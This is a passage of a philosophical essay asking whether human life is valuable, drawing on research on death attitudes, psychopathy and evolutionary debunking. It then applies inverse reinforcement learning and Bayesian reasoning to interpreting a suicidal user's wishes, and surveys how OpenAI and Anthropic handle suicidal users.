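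Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological connections between earlier and later experiences, with no further self that continues or ends. He reported that after he came to believe this, his death seemed less bad, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others. He gave no sign of having lost all concern for his own life.

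Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, distinguishes having good reason to care less about death from actually caring less, and doubts that arguments like Parfit's reliably make people care less. He also points out that an argument that makes a friend's death hurt less may do so only by weakening the attachment to the friend. Parfit's greater concern for people in general is compatible with a weaker attachment to particular friends.

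Buddhist monks and nuns are a natural test because their religion teaches that there is no lasting self. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared Tibetan Buddhists in Indian monasteries with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. The monastics denied more strongly than the other groups that anything in them stayed the same over time, and 95% of them said this belief helped them cope with death. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, their fear of the self being destroyed averaged 5.74, while no other group averaged more than 3.63. Buddhist scholars thought a good Buddhist should score about 2. On the full fear-of-death scale, which also covers fears such as what would happen to one's family, the monastics were about as afraid as most other groups.

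The researchers also asked people to imagine that they had six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could keep the dose or give it to a stranger. Even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years, 72.1% of the monastics said they would keep it, compared with 25.7% of American Christians, 31.2% of non-religious Americans and 34.3% of Hindus.

This is good evidence that people can deny having a self and still strongly want to live. It is also some evidence that the monastics cared less about strangers than the other groups did, though they may have answered more honestly, or may have thought that a monk's life would do more good. None of them were long-term meditators, and Buddhists themselves say that philosophy alone can't remove the instinctive sense of self.

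For *Advanced Meditators' Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life*, Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 experienced meditators. About 29% saw death as natural and something to accept without fear, while 40% thought consciousness continues after death. People who expect their consciousness to continue may be calm because they don't believe they are losing anything, so their calm is weak evidence of how much they value their lives.

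*Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025) measured 38 meditators' brain responses to pictures of faces paired with words about death. The brain normally reacts when one face replaces another. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* describes earlier research in which this reaction disappeared when people saw their own face with a word about death, as though the brain treated death as something that happens to others. The researchers interpreted the meditators' responses as acceptance of death, and these responses were associated with higher well-being.

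Long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink from South America, show a different pattern. *Embracing change* found that they feared death less than non-users, and that their greater acceptance that nothing lasts accounted for the difference. But the brain study of ayahuasca users still found the automatic response that researchers call death denial, and this response was associated with greater satisfaction with life. Inferring an attitude towards death from a brain signal takes a lot of interpretation, and none of these studies asked people how much they wanted to go on living. Still, the meditators' higher well-being gives no reason to think they had come to value their lives less.

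## What the exceptions show about reasons

A monk may stop caring whether he lives, and a man with psychopathy may never have cared whether anyone else does. They could be mistaken, like someone who thinks that 7 times 8 is 54, or they could just differ from other people, like someone who dislikes opera. If they are mistaken, they have missed something true, but if they just differ, valuing life is only something that most people do.

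Philosophers usually discuss this question in terms of reasons. By a reason, they mean a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it moves anyone. A child's cries from a pond are a reason to go and look, and most people would say this is true even for a passer-by who doesn't care about children.

### Moral rationalism and the amoralist

Moral rationalism is the view that moral demands are demands of reason. Kant held a strong version, on which a person who treats others as worthless is reasoning badly, whatever he feels. Hume, by contrast, thought morality rests on feeling, a view philosophers now call sentimentalism. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

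Zarpentine distinguishes two claims within rationalism. The conceptual claim is roughly that when people call an act wrong, part of what they mean is that everyone has a reason not to do it. The substantive claim is that everyone does have such reasons. Someone could accept the conceptual claim, reject the substantive one, and conclude that ordinary moral talk is mistaken. Zarpentine would rather reject both claims than give up morality.

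An amoralist is a person who understands moral judgements but is not moved by them. If he is also fully rational, he threatens the substantive claim. An amoralist would also refute motivational internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it. David Brink used the amoralist to argue against internalism in 1989. Michael Smith replied that an amoralist doesn't really judge anything to be wrong, and uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong, much as a colour-blind man can learn which traffic light other people call red.

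People with psychopathy look like real amoralists, since most of them can say that killing is wrong. But some talk about morality oddly. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, repeats an interview in which a man described raping and murdering a woman and then recommended "caring, communication and compassion" as the secret of a good relationship. Smith could say that this man had learned the words without the concepts. But Adina Roskies has argued that psychopaths' moral concepts, even if impaired, are probably still moral concepts.

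A person can fail to respond to a reason in several ways. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, uses the example of consent. A man may not realise that a woman doesn't consent to something, he may realise it but not see it as a reason to stop, or he may see that it is a reason and not be moved. He is an amoralist only in the third case.

Finlay suspects that psychopaths often don't see the reason at all. Their moral verdicts are close to other people's, but they give other people's welfare no weight in their decisions, so Finlay concludes that they are trying to report everyone else's standards. Here Finlay comes close to assuming that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and then ignore the judgement, which is what internalists and their critics disagree about. Wonderly points out that the debate won't progress much until both sides agree on a test for moral judgement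 that doesn't assume the presence or absence of motivation.

### Nichols's argument and the replies

Shaun Nichols, who later studied the fear of death among Tibetan monastics, argued in 2002 that psychopaths threaten moral rationalism. Wonderly's summary of the argument comes to this:

1. If moral judgement depends on reason, people who judge badly should also reason badly.
2. Psychopaths judge badly, because they have trouble telling moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school.
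3. Psychopaths don't reason badly. Young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can tell the two kinds of wrong apart, so the task can't require much reasoning.
4. Psychopaths do have weak emotional responses to other people's distress.
5. So moral judgement depends on emotion, and rationalism is false.

Later experiments have weakened the second premise, since prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did on a revised version of the task. If psychopaths judge normally, Nichols's argument fails. But rationalists gain little from this, because someone who judges normally, reasons well and still doesn't care is a rational amoralist. They have more to gain by attacking the third premise, as Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom did.

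Kennett (2006) concluded in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* that the evidence is compatible with rationalism. Psychopaths can work out how to get what they want in the next hour, but Kennett thinks they have no coherent, long-term idea of their own goals. A man may announce in the morning that he will be a professional athlete and decide by evening to become a doctor, with no training for either and no plan to get any. Psychopaths also use disproportionate means, like Hare's offender, who robbed a petrol station to save himself a short walk. In Kennett's view, a rational agent must be able to step back from a desire, ask whether it gives him a reason to act, and then act on the answer. Children begin to develop this ability at about the age they start to tell moral rules from conventions, which suggests that the two abilities are linked.

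Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, likewise argued that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, so rationalists can explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. Maibom emphasised psychopaths' impulsiveness, inflated ideas of their own abilities, and trouble changing course when things go badly. These faults make it harder for them to choose effective means to their ends. They also make it harder to apply Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, because people with an inflated view of themselves tend to think the principle doesn't apply to them.

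Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti doubt that the experiments show psychopaths to be irrational. They argue that psychopaths often miss information outside the focus of their attention, and so don't know all the means available to them, but can still choose sensibly among those they know. This fits the old gambling experiment, in which a forced pause helped psychopathic prisoners stop in time.

Even if Kennett and Maibom are right that psychopaths reason poorly about their own ends, this may not explain why they don't care about others. Many compulsive gamblers plan badly but love their children. Poor planning also belongs mainly to the impulsive side of psychopathy, not the cold side, so these replies would not cover someone who plans his life carefully but is indifferent to others.

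In *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, Coates (2017) offers a possible defence of moral rationalism. He accepts that psychopaths' main deficits are emotional but argues that emotions are part of how people respond to reasons. A driver who felt no alarm on seeing a child in the road would be slower to brake, despite having an excellent reason to do so. On this view, psychopaths respond badly to reasons because they feel so little.

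This defence makes rationalism compatible with nearly all the evidence, but it narrows the gap between rationalism and sentimentalism. Rationalists and sentimentalists now agree that a person needs certain feelings to respond properly to other people. Rationalists add that someone without those feelings is failing to respond to a reason that exists. Experiments on psychopaths can't test this claim, because they can show that a man isn't moved by a stranger's fear, and perhaps that he doesn't understand it, but not whether the fear gave him a reason.

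In *Valuing others*, Baxter (2017) accepts the rationalists' addition but argues that the most severe psychopaths are not to blame for ignoring other people's interests. Baxter holds that those interests do give them reasons, though they give a wolf none, but that these psychopaths can't recognise the reasons because they never develop the ability to recognise other people as sources of value. On this account, someone could be mistaken about the value of other people's lives without being morally responsible for the mistake.

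Finlay compares a man who sees no reason to care about other people with one who sees no reason to care about his own future. Each asks why he should care, and Finlay finds the two questions about equally hard to answer. Nearly everyone cares about their own future, but there is no obvious way to persuade someone who doesn't. If a man is irrational to ignore his own agony next year just because he doesn't care about it now, he may also be irrational to ignore somebody else's. If indifference to others merely makes him different, it is unclear why indifference to his own future should make him irrational.

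### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Realists about value believe that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. If they are right, an indifferent man could be mistaken about other people's lives even if no amount of thought would change his mind. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain how people came to know such truths. With survival as the example, the argument goes like this:

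1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people judge to be valuable. Creatures drawn towards danger left few descendants, so people now tend to judge that they have a reason to do whatever helps them survive.
2. Realists must say whether this influence had any relation to the independent truth about value.
3. If it had none, selection pushed people's judgements around without regard to the truth. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of those judgements were true.
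4. If it had some relation, the obvious one is tracking. Selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value, because recognising them was useful.
5. But there is a better explanation. Judging survival to be worthwhile made our ancestors run from predators, and running kept them alive whether or not the judgement was true.
6. So realists must either accept that most value judgements are probably false or rely on an inferior scientific explanation.

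Street thinks people inherited something simpler than beliefs about reasons, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and that their considered judgements grew out of it. If people had evolved like social insects, they might have felt that their own survival was good only when it was useful to the community, and their considered judgements would probably have differed accordingly. Street also lists judgements that hardly anyone makes, such as that we owe more to complete strangers than to our own children. Selection explains very well why these judgements are rare.

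Street compares a person whose values come from selection to a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. He might get there, but only by luck. An obvious reply is that people can steer by reflecting on their values. They have done this for thousands of years, and many have rejected inclinations that evolution gave them, such as the desire for revenge. Street answers that people can test a value only against their other values. If selection distorted all of them, people who reflect are judging distorted values by other distorted values.

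Learning that a belief has a distorted origin can give someone reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has any good reason to hold it. Street's argument implies that, if realism is correct, the judgement that survival is good is in the same position.

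Street's own solution is to give up realism. If what is valuable for a person depends on what they would value after reflection, it is unsurprising that people's values tend to match what is valuable for them. Natural selection helped make people value survival, and on this view survival is worth pursuing for people who value it.

### How realists reply

David Enoch's reply assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards judgements that helped them survive. If survival is good, many of those judgements will have favoured something good, even though people's ancestors did not form them by detecting moral truths. This would explain why values match the truth, and the only luck involved is that selection favours something good. Erik Wielenberg made a similar argument about rights. He suggested that the mental capacities that allow a creature to believe it has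 rights also give it rights, so creatures that hold the belief will tend to be correct.

Critics object that Enoch assumes the kind of judgement that Street questions. Enoch can answer that nobody could defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on something they had seen. This seems a fair defence of realists who already believe that survival is good, but it doesn't help with a man who calmly sees no point in living, because he would have to grant that survival is good before the argument could begin.

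Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers separately what follows if an evaluative claim is true and if it is false, so no one has to grant the claim in advance. Applied to survival, the argument would run roughly as follows. If survival is usually good, selection has led people to a truth, and realists can accept their good luck. If it isn't, selection has misled people, and scepticism about their judgements is correct rather than absurd. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case. But the argument leaves people unable to tell which case they are in, which a realist would hope to know.

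Other critics say that Street's argument proves too much, because selection shaped people's beliefs about everything. Street can answer that believing a lion is nearby helps a person survive mainly when there is a lion nearby, so the truth of the belief helps explain why it is useful. But the truth of "survival is good" seems to add nothing to the explanation of why believing it was useful. Mathematics is a harder case, because it is unclear whether the usefulness of arithmetic depends on independent mathematical facts.

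Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolutionary explanations more selectively. They argue that these explanations undermine self-interested values but not universal benevolence, since selection gave people little reason to care about distant strangers. If they are right, the value people place on their own lives is suspect because it is so widespread, and concern for strangers is better supported even though fewer people feel it. But people could have reached universal benevolence by extending the concern for kin and neighbours that selection did favour, in which case its origins would be suspect too.

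Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that for the most part we can learn nothing from evolution about what ultimately makes something a reason. That seems right about Street's positive view. Even if realists can't explain how people know that survival is good, it doesn't follow that survival is good because people value it. Street's argument shows, at most, that realists owe an explanation, which leaves open whether an indifferent man is mistaken.

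### A consistent Caligula

On Street's view, a person can still be wrong about her reasons, because she can fail to see what follows from her own values. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) illustrates this with a diner who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that it is endangered. If she cares about endangered species, she had a reason not to order it, even though she didn't realise this. Her reasons depend on what she would judge if she were fully coherent, imaginative and informed.

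By this test, many people who want to die are mistaken about their reasons. If a man cares about his family and wrongly believes they would be better off without him, his own values give him a reason to live. Others can tell him so without appealing to a truth beyond those values.

The test has a more disturbing result for someone whose values are cruel but consistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people for fun and whose values contain no inconsistency that reflection could expose. Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics", and another example is a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass.

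*Objectivity and Truth* (2010) uses Caligula to compare the main positions. Kantians say he couldn't exist, because anyone who reasons consistently must end up valuing other people. Humeans such as Street say he could exist and could then have a reason to torture. Realists agree he could exist but say he would be wrong to act on his values.

Street thinks realists should find the eccentrics unsettling because, if there is an independent truth about value, countless coherent systems of values might match it, and people have no more right than the grass-counter to think they hold the winning ticket. *Moral Lottery* (2011) objects that tickets in a real lottery have equal odds because of how the draw works, and that nothing similar requires us to give every system of values equal odds. This is a good objection, but people's grounds for thinking that kindness is likelier than grass-counting to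 be valuable come from their own values, so it won't reassure anyone who already doubts those values.

Real psychopaths may not be coherent eccentrics. Hare's offender plainly isn't one, because he wanted to enjoy a party but did something likely to put him in prison. Hopster thinks that even the historical Caligula was probably mistaken by his own standards, since he was known for killing on a whim and not for careful reflection. Street has written that a properly imagined eccentric would look like "an interesting visitor from another planet". *Psychopathy Unmasked* (Larsen, 2025) argues that research has never confirmed the common claims about psychopaths, including that they reliably lack empathy or impulse control. If so, we can infer very little from a diagnosis of psychopathy about whether someone is a coherent eccentric.

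But correcting a psychopath's incoherence might not make him care about anyone. If Hare's offender became patient and well informed, he would walk home for his wallet instead of robbing the attendant, but perhaps only because the robbery no longer seemed worthwhile. Torturing people for fun is a strange aim to keep after full reflection. Indifference is much less strange, since ordinary people live fairly coherent lives while caring almost nothing about most deaths far away. A man who extended that attitude to everyone would need far fewer unusual features than Caligula. Nobody has shown that such a man exists or given a good reason to think that he couldn't.

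Hopster argues that ordinary moral thought may not imply that Caligula is mistaken. In experiments by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, people tended to say that one side must be wrong when two members of their own culture disagreed about a moral question, but they were less inclined to say so when one side was an extraterrestrial. These results may support Hopster's claim if Caligula is imagined as an extraterrestrial, but they also suggest that most people would call a psychopath from their own culture mistaken.

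Philosophers have also imagined people with eccentric attitudes toward their own lives. Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational. Street defended the man by imagining him in more detail, as someone who becomes so detached every Tuesday that pain hardly troubles him.

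*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that this man isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer on them. A fair test would be to offer him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday that he would believe was a Wednesday while he suffered. If he picks the intense suffering just because it falls on a Tuesday, he seems as irrational as before.

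This suggests a way to judge people who don't mind dying. A monk who has lost his attachment to his life resembles Street's detached man. His other attitudes explain his indifference, which doesn't depend on an arbitrary date. A man who wanted to live in every month except March would resemble Parfit's man. Real people who calmly prefer not to live are much more like the monk, so it is hard to call them irrational on these grounds, although they may still be wrong about how their lives could go.

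### Lewis and ideal conditions

The philosopher David Lewis tried to explain what value is in terms of human psychology alone. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant wanting to want it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that we know vividly what it would be like for it to be real.

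A depressed woman who doesn't want to live but wishes she did still values her life in Lewis's sense. Another woman, in a suicidal crisis, may not even want to want to live. Under Lewis's theory, whether living is a value for her depends on how she would respond if she could vividly imagine both the coming years, including the weeks after the crisis passed, and what her death would do to her sister. Most people in a short crisis would very probably value living if they could imagine this. A patient with severe pain and only days left might imagine those days perfectly and still not want them, but she could agree that a healthy life is a value.

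Depression complicates the test because it can make a good future almost impossible to imagine. If a depressed woman imagines next year only as more of the same, she is not in ideal conditions, however long she thinks about it. But a defender of the theory can't treat every gloomy conclusion as a failure of imagination. It would be fairer to check whether she can remember and describe times when she was well and what she valued then.

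The same test may not lead a psychopath to value other people. Wonderly quotes a rapist who said he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been scared himself "and it wasn't unpleasant". He had not vividly imagined what his victims felt. If he had fully grasped their terror, he might have wanted to be someone who cared about it. But vivid imagination makes a difference only to someone disposed to respond with concern. A sadist may imagine his victim's terror very well and enjoy it, and an indifferent man may imagine it and not care.

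Much then depends on who "we" are. If "we" means all human beings, then other people's lives are not a value if even one person would remain indifferent to them under ideal conditions, which seems absurd. Lewis preferred "we" to mean, roughly, the speaker and people like the speaker in relevant ways. On that reading, most people speak truly when they say that other people's lives are valuable, and an incurably indifferent man might speak truly when he denies it, without contradicting them.

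Lewis conceded that this falls short of what many people mean by value. He thought that, strictly speaking, nothing may deserve the name, but that what we would be disposed to value comes close enough to use it. That may be good enough for a suicidal person, because the theory appeals to what she herself would care about. It is less satisfying to tell a murderer's victim that her life is valuable to people like her.

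### From "nearly all value it" to "it is valuable"

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it. Critics, most famously G. E. Moore, pointed out that the comparison fails. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, and people can desire things that aren't worth desiring.

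The inference from "nearly all people value life" to "life is valuable" is invalid for the same reason. The premise is about people's attitudes and the conclusion is about what deserves those attitudes, so the premise could be true and the conclusion false. If the inference were valid, it would also justify vengeance in any society where nearly everyone valued it.

Someone could close the gap between being valued and being valuable by defining "valuable" as "valued by nearly everyone". But conclusions about what is good should ideally lead to action, as Clarke-Doane (2026) observes in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. A man who learned that life was valuable only in this sense could agree and still ask why he should do anything about it.

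Agreement can still be evidence. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But this requires them to be better than chance and to make their mistakes independently. A hundred people who read the time from the same broken clock are no more reliable than one. If Street is right about selection, people's judgements that survival is good are a bit like those readings, because selection would have produced them whether or not they were true. So a realist could learn little more from near-universal agreement than from a few careful people.

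Agreement across different cultures, temperaments and circumstances is stronger evidence, because a single bias is less likely to explain it. Hopster gives this variety a larger role, arguing that a moral judgement is more objective the more varied the standpoints from which it follows. He considers simple agreement only the weakest kind of objectivity. On this view, unusual cases are more informative than additional ordinary ones. A cancer patient who asks for help to die may still want her children to live, and a Jain who is no longer attached to her own life still holds that nobody should harm others. The judgement that other people's lives matter therefore seems to follow from some standpoints that lack attachment to one's own life. It would not follow from the standpoint of a man who cared about nobody and would not change his mind even under ideal conditions.

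## Learning one person's values from behaviour

A depressed patient's doctor, her sister and an AI system that talks to her can judge what she values only from what she says and does, because nobody can put her into Lewis's ideal conditions and see what she then values. AI researchers have framed this difficulty as the mathematical problem of inferring a person's values from a record of their choices and a model of how they make mistakes.

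### From choices back to values

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published use. Researchers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used the results to recommend better routes.

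Travellers don't always take the route they would like best, so the method needs a model of error. The usual one is the noisy-choice formula:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / σ)

Here P(a | s) is the probability that a person in situation s chooses option a, and the sum runs over every option a′ open to them. Q(s, a) is the value they expect from choosing a, which combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of what they think will follow. The number σ sets how noisy their choices are. If a driver values one route at 10 and another at 8, he takes the better one 73% of the time when σ is 2, and 98% of the time when σ is 0.5.

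In this model, mistakes are random and bad mistakes are rare. This poorly describes a smoker who has bought a pack a day for thirty years. A random mistake would not recur nearly 11,000 times, so even with noise added, the model still can't explain her purchases as the result of being unable to quit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a person would need a perfect estimate of every option's value to make mistakes in exactly the way the formula describes.

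Q also mixes what a person wants with what they expect. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, a shopper who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. His choice fits both explanations, though an observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake.

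### One message with two explanations

Suppose that a father tells a chatbot late one night that he wants to die. Two explanations fit his message:

- **Settled preference.** He sees his future accurately, has thought about it for a long time, and does not want to go on living.
- **Distorted forecast.** He would want to live if he saw his future accurately, but tonight he is badly wrong about it.

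A formula from de Font-Reaulx shows how a distorted forecast can do this much damage. The value of an outcome to a person is what it is worth to him for its own sake, plus the difference he thinks it makes to other things he values. Suppose the father with the distorted forecast cares only about his daughter doing well, and values that at 10. He thinks he is a burden, so he gives her a 40% chance of doing well if he lives and 60% if he dies. Living is then worth 10 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −2 to him. If her real chances are 80% with him and 30% without him, an accurate forecast would raise that value to 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 without any change in how much he loves her.

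A father with a settled preference might also value going on living at −2, but with an accurate forecast. We can model the message as a noisy choice between saying that he wants to live, worth −2, and saying that he wants to die, worth 0. Under either explanation, with σ at 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that the father says he wants to die. The message is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other, and an observer has to rely on her prior, the probability she gave each explanation before reading it.

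Later evidence can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that 5% of the people who send such messages have a settled preference. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a settled preference by how many times as likely that evidence is under that explanation as under the other.

| What the observer learns | Chance if settled | Chance if distorted | Probability that it is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
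| He says he wants to die | 88% | 88% | 5% |
| He still says so three days later | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| He still says so after recovering from depression | 90% | 5% | 74% |

If the wish had gone after three days, the probability of a settled preference would have fallen below 1%. In practice the wish is more likely to pass than to last, since most wishes formed in a crisis pass.

His forecasts are evidence too. If he predicts that nobody will call him this week and three friends do, it becomes more likely that a distorted forecast explains his wish to die. The same is true if the wish goes away after his daughter tells him how much she needs him. In the app study of suicidal thinking, people predicted their own next day fairly well, so the worst errors may be in predictions about next year rather than tomorrow.

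There are other explanations besides these two. Many suicidal people want to live and to die at the same time. A man may also want to live if his conditions are decent, but correctly expect them to stay bleak. Correcting his beliefs won't help him, but treating his pain or finding him somewhere to live might.

The self-regarding claim sets the prior in this calculation. "Nearly everyone values their own life" supports a low starting probability for a settled preference. An observer who started from 1 in 1,000 would reach about 5% on the evidence in the table, and further evidence could raise her estimate. If she started from "everyone values their own life", her estimate would begin at zero, and nothing the man said or did could raise it.

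### Why longer observation doesn't settle it

The percentages in the table rest on assumptions about how wishes behave under each explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such assumptions cannot be learned from behaviour alone. They described a person as a reward function and a "planner", which includes all the person's biases and mistakes and turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A woman who takes her blood pressure tablets may want to live and choose well, or she may want to die and choose as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict that she will take every tablet, so watching her for another decade wouldn't show which is correct.

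Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second description, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some absurd descriptions are probably simpler than the true one. In one, people want nothing and just behave as they do. In another, everyone wants to do exactly what they are doing at every moment, so no smoker regrets smoking and no suicide attempt is a mistake.

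They concluded that an AI system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about who is being irrational. "People want to live" seems to be one of these assumptions. Another is that what a man says after recovering counts for more than what he said when he was most unwell. This assumption seems right, but nobody could learn it just by watching his behaviour.

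Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that people's forecasts match the real probabilities. Alternatively, they assume they know what people want and use that to infer their forecasts. Rawat and Rust cite researchers who assumed that professional tennis players want to win when they serve, and so could infer the players' beliefs about where to aim. An observer can't make either assumption about the father, because the observer is trying to find out how accurate his forecast is.

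In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from experience how often each turns out well. They proved that if the user misperceives results at a fixed rate, his choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options turn out well at different rates. Suppose that 60% of a woman's outings go well, but she registers only half of the good ones as good. She will behave like someone with accurate perception whose outings go well 30% of the time. An observer who sees only how often she goes out can't tell whether she misperceives good outings or has few of them, and so can't tell whether she needs treatment for depression or better company.

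Biechy and colleagues showed that an observer can detect whether someone explains away results that contradict their beliefs by making a favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives the option up, while a biased one carries on. Nobody should test a suicidal person by arranging failures, and the test wouldn't work on the woman who often mistakes good outings for bad ones, since she registers bad ones correctly. It looks kinder and more informative for her friends to arrange a run of outings that all go well. She would still think that half had gone badly, whereas someone who perceived them accurately would soon want to go out more.

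Other recent results are mixed. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering people's values from their choices in economic games, with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimating preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than estimating either alone, though the choices came from language models playing assigned characters. Predictive accuracy also can't distinguish between two descriptions that predict the same choices. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

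*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to value learning, much as critics objected to Mill, on the grounds that what people choose doesn't establish what they ought to choose. But the father's doctor only needs to know whether the father would value his own life if he weren't mistaken about it, not whether life is valuable.

### Obeying a passing wish and overriding a settled one

An assistant that took every message as a statement of the user's values would assume the father had made up his mind, and based on the numbers above, it would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

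One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. Suppose that making a man with a settled preference wait another week counts as a loss of 1, and that the death of a man who would have wanted to live counts as a loss of 1,000. A doctor should then treat the wish as settled only if she is more than 99.9% sure, so even the 74% in the table is far too low. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives a more general reason to wait by proving that, under broad conditions, a person can expect to gain from pausing to refine their values before acting on them.

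The balance changes for a woman with cancer who has three weeks to live. Waiting another week would use up a third of her remaining time, and a mistake would shorten her life by weeks rather than decades. If wrongly acting on her wish would be 10 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, her doctor needs to be about 91% sure before acting. Her wish has also stayed the same for months and through several conversations with doctors, which is evidence that the father's first message lacked.

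A doctor who overrides her because "everyone wants to live" has made the opposite mistake, and so has an AI system that classifies her request as a symptom without looking further. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a good decision can look bad when the record omits something the decision-maker knew. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decision look sensible. The woman's notes might record that her pain is under control but not that she can no longer follow a conversation with her grandchildren. If one missing fact of that kind would explain her request, someone should ask her about it before concluding that she is confused.

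De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should serve what a person actually wants or what they would want with accurate beliefs. His example is a smoker who wrongly thinks that smoking is nearly harmless. For the father, the informed want is clearly the better guide. But anyone allowed to act on another person's "informed" wants has great power over them, and could call any disagreement a false belief. To guard against this, the observer should be able to name the belief and show that it is false, and should accept the person's answer once they have understood the correction.

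### How AI companies treat suicidal users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes retraining the chatbot with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. The Star (2025) gives the share of messages as 0.05%. None of these figures shows how many of the suicidal wishes lasted.

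ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests for harmful information, encourage users to contact someone they trust or a professional, and give details of local crisis services, such as the 988 line in the United States. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that it is also trained to recognise indirect warning signs that emerge over time. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported that the company had begun to send some conversations showing acute distress to its slower reasoning models, and planned to let users name trusted contacts. For users under 18, OpenAI requires extra care with self-harm and suicide.

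OpenAI has also introduced "safety summaries", which carry relevant warning signs from one conversation into later ones. It consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about when to create them and how long they should stay relevant. Without such memory, a chatbot would start each night with no record of the father's earlier conversations, so it could not learn whether his wish had lasted three hours or three months.

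On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new section covers how models should use memories and other context to work out what someone intends. Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version had the heading "Do not encourage self-harm". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the new version similar in philosophy and practice.

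Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instructs Claude to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, regardless of what the business using the model has asked for. It also instructs Claude to weigh welfare against autonomy when a user wants help with something legal that endangers only that user, and generally to favour autonomy.

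### How well the responses work

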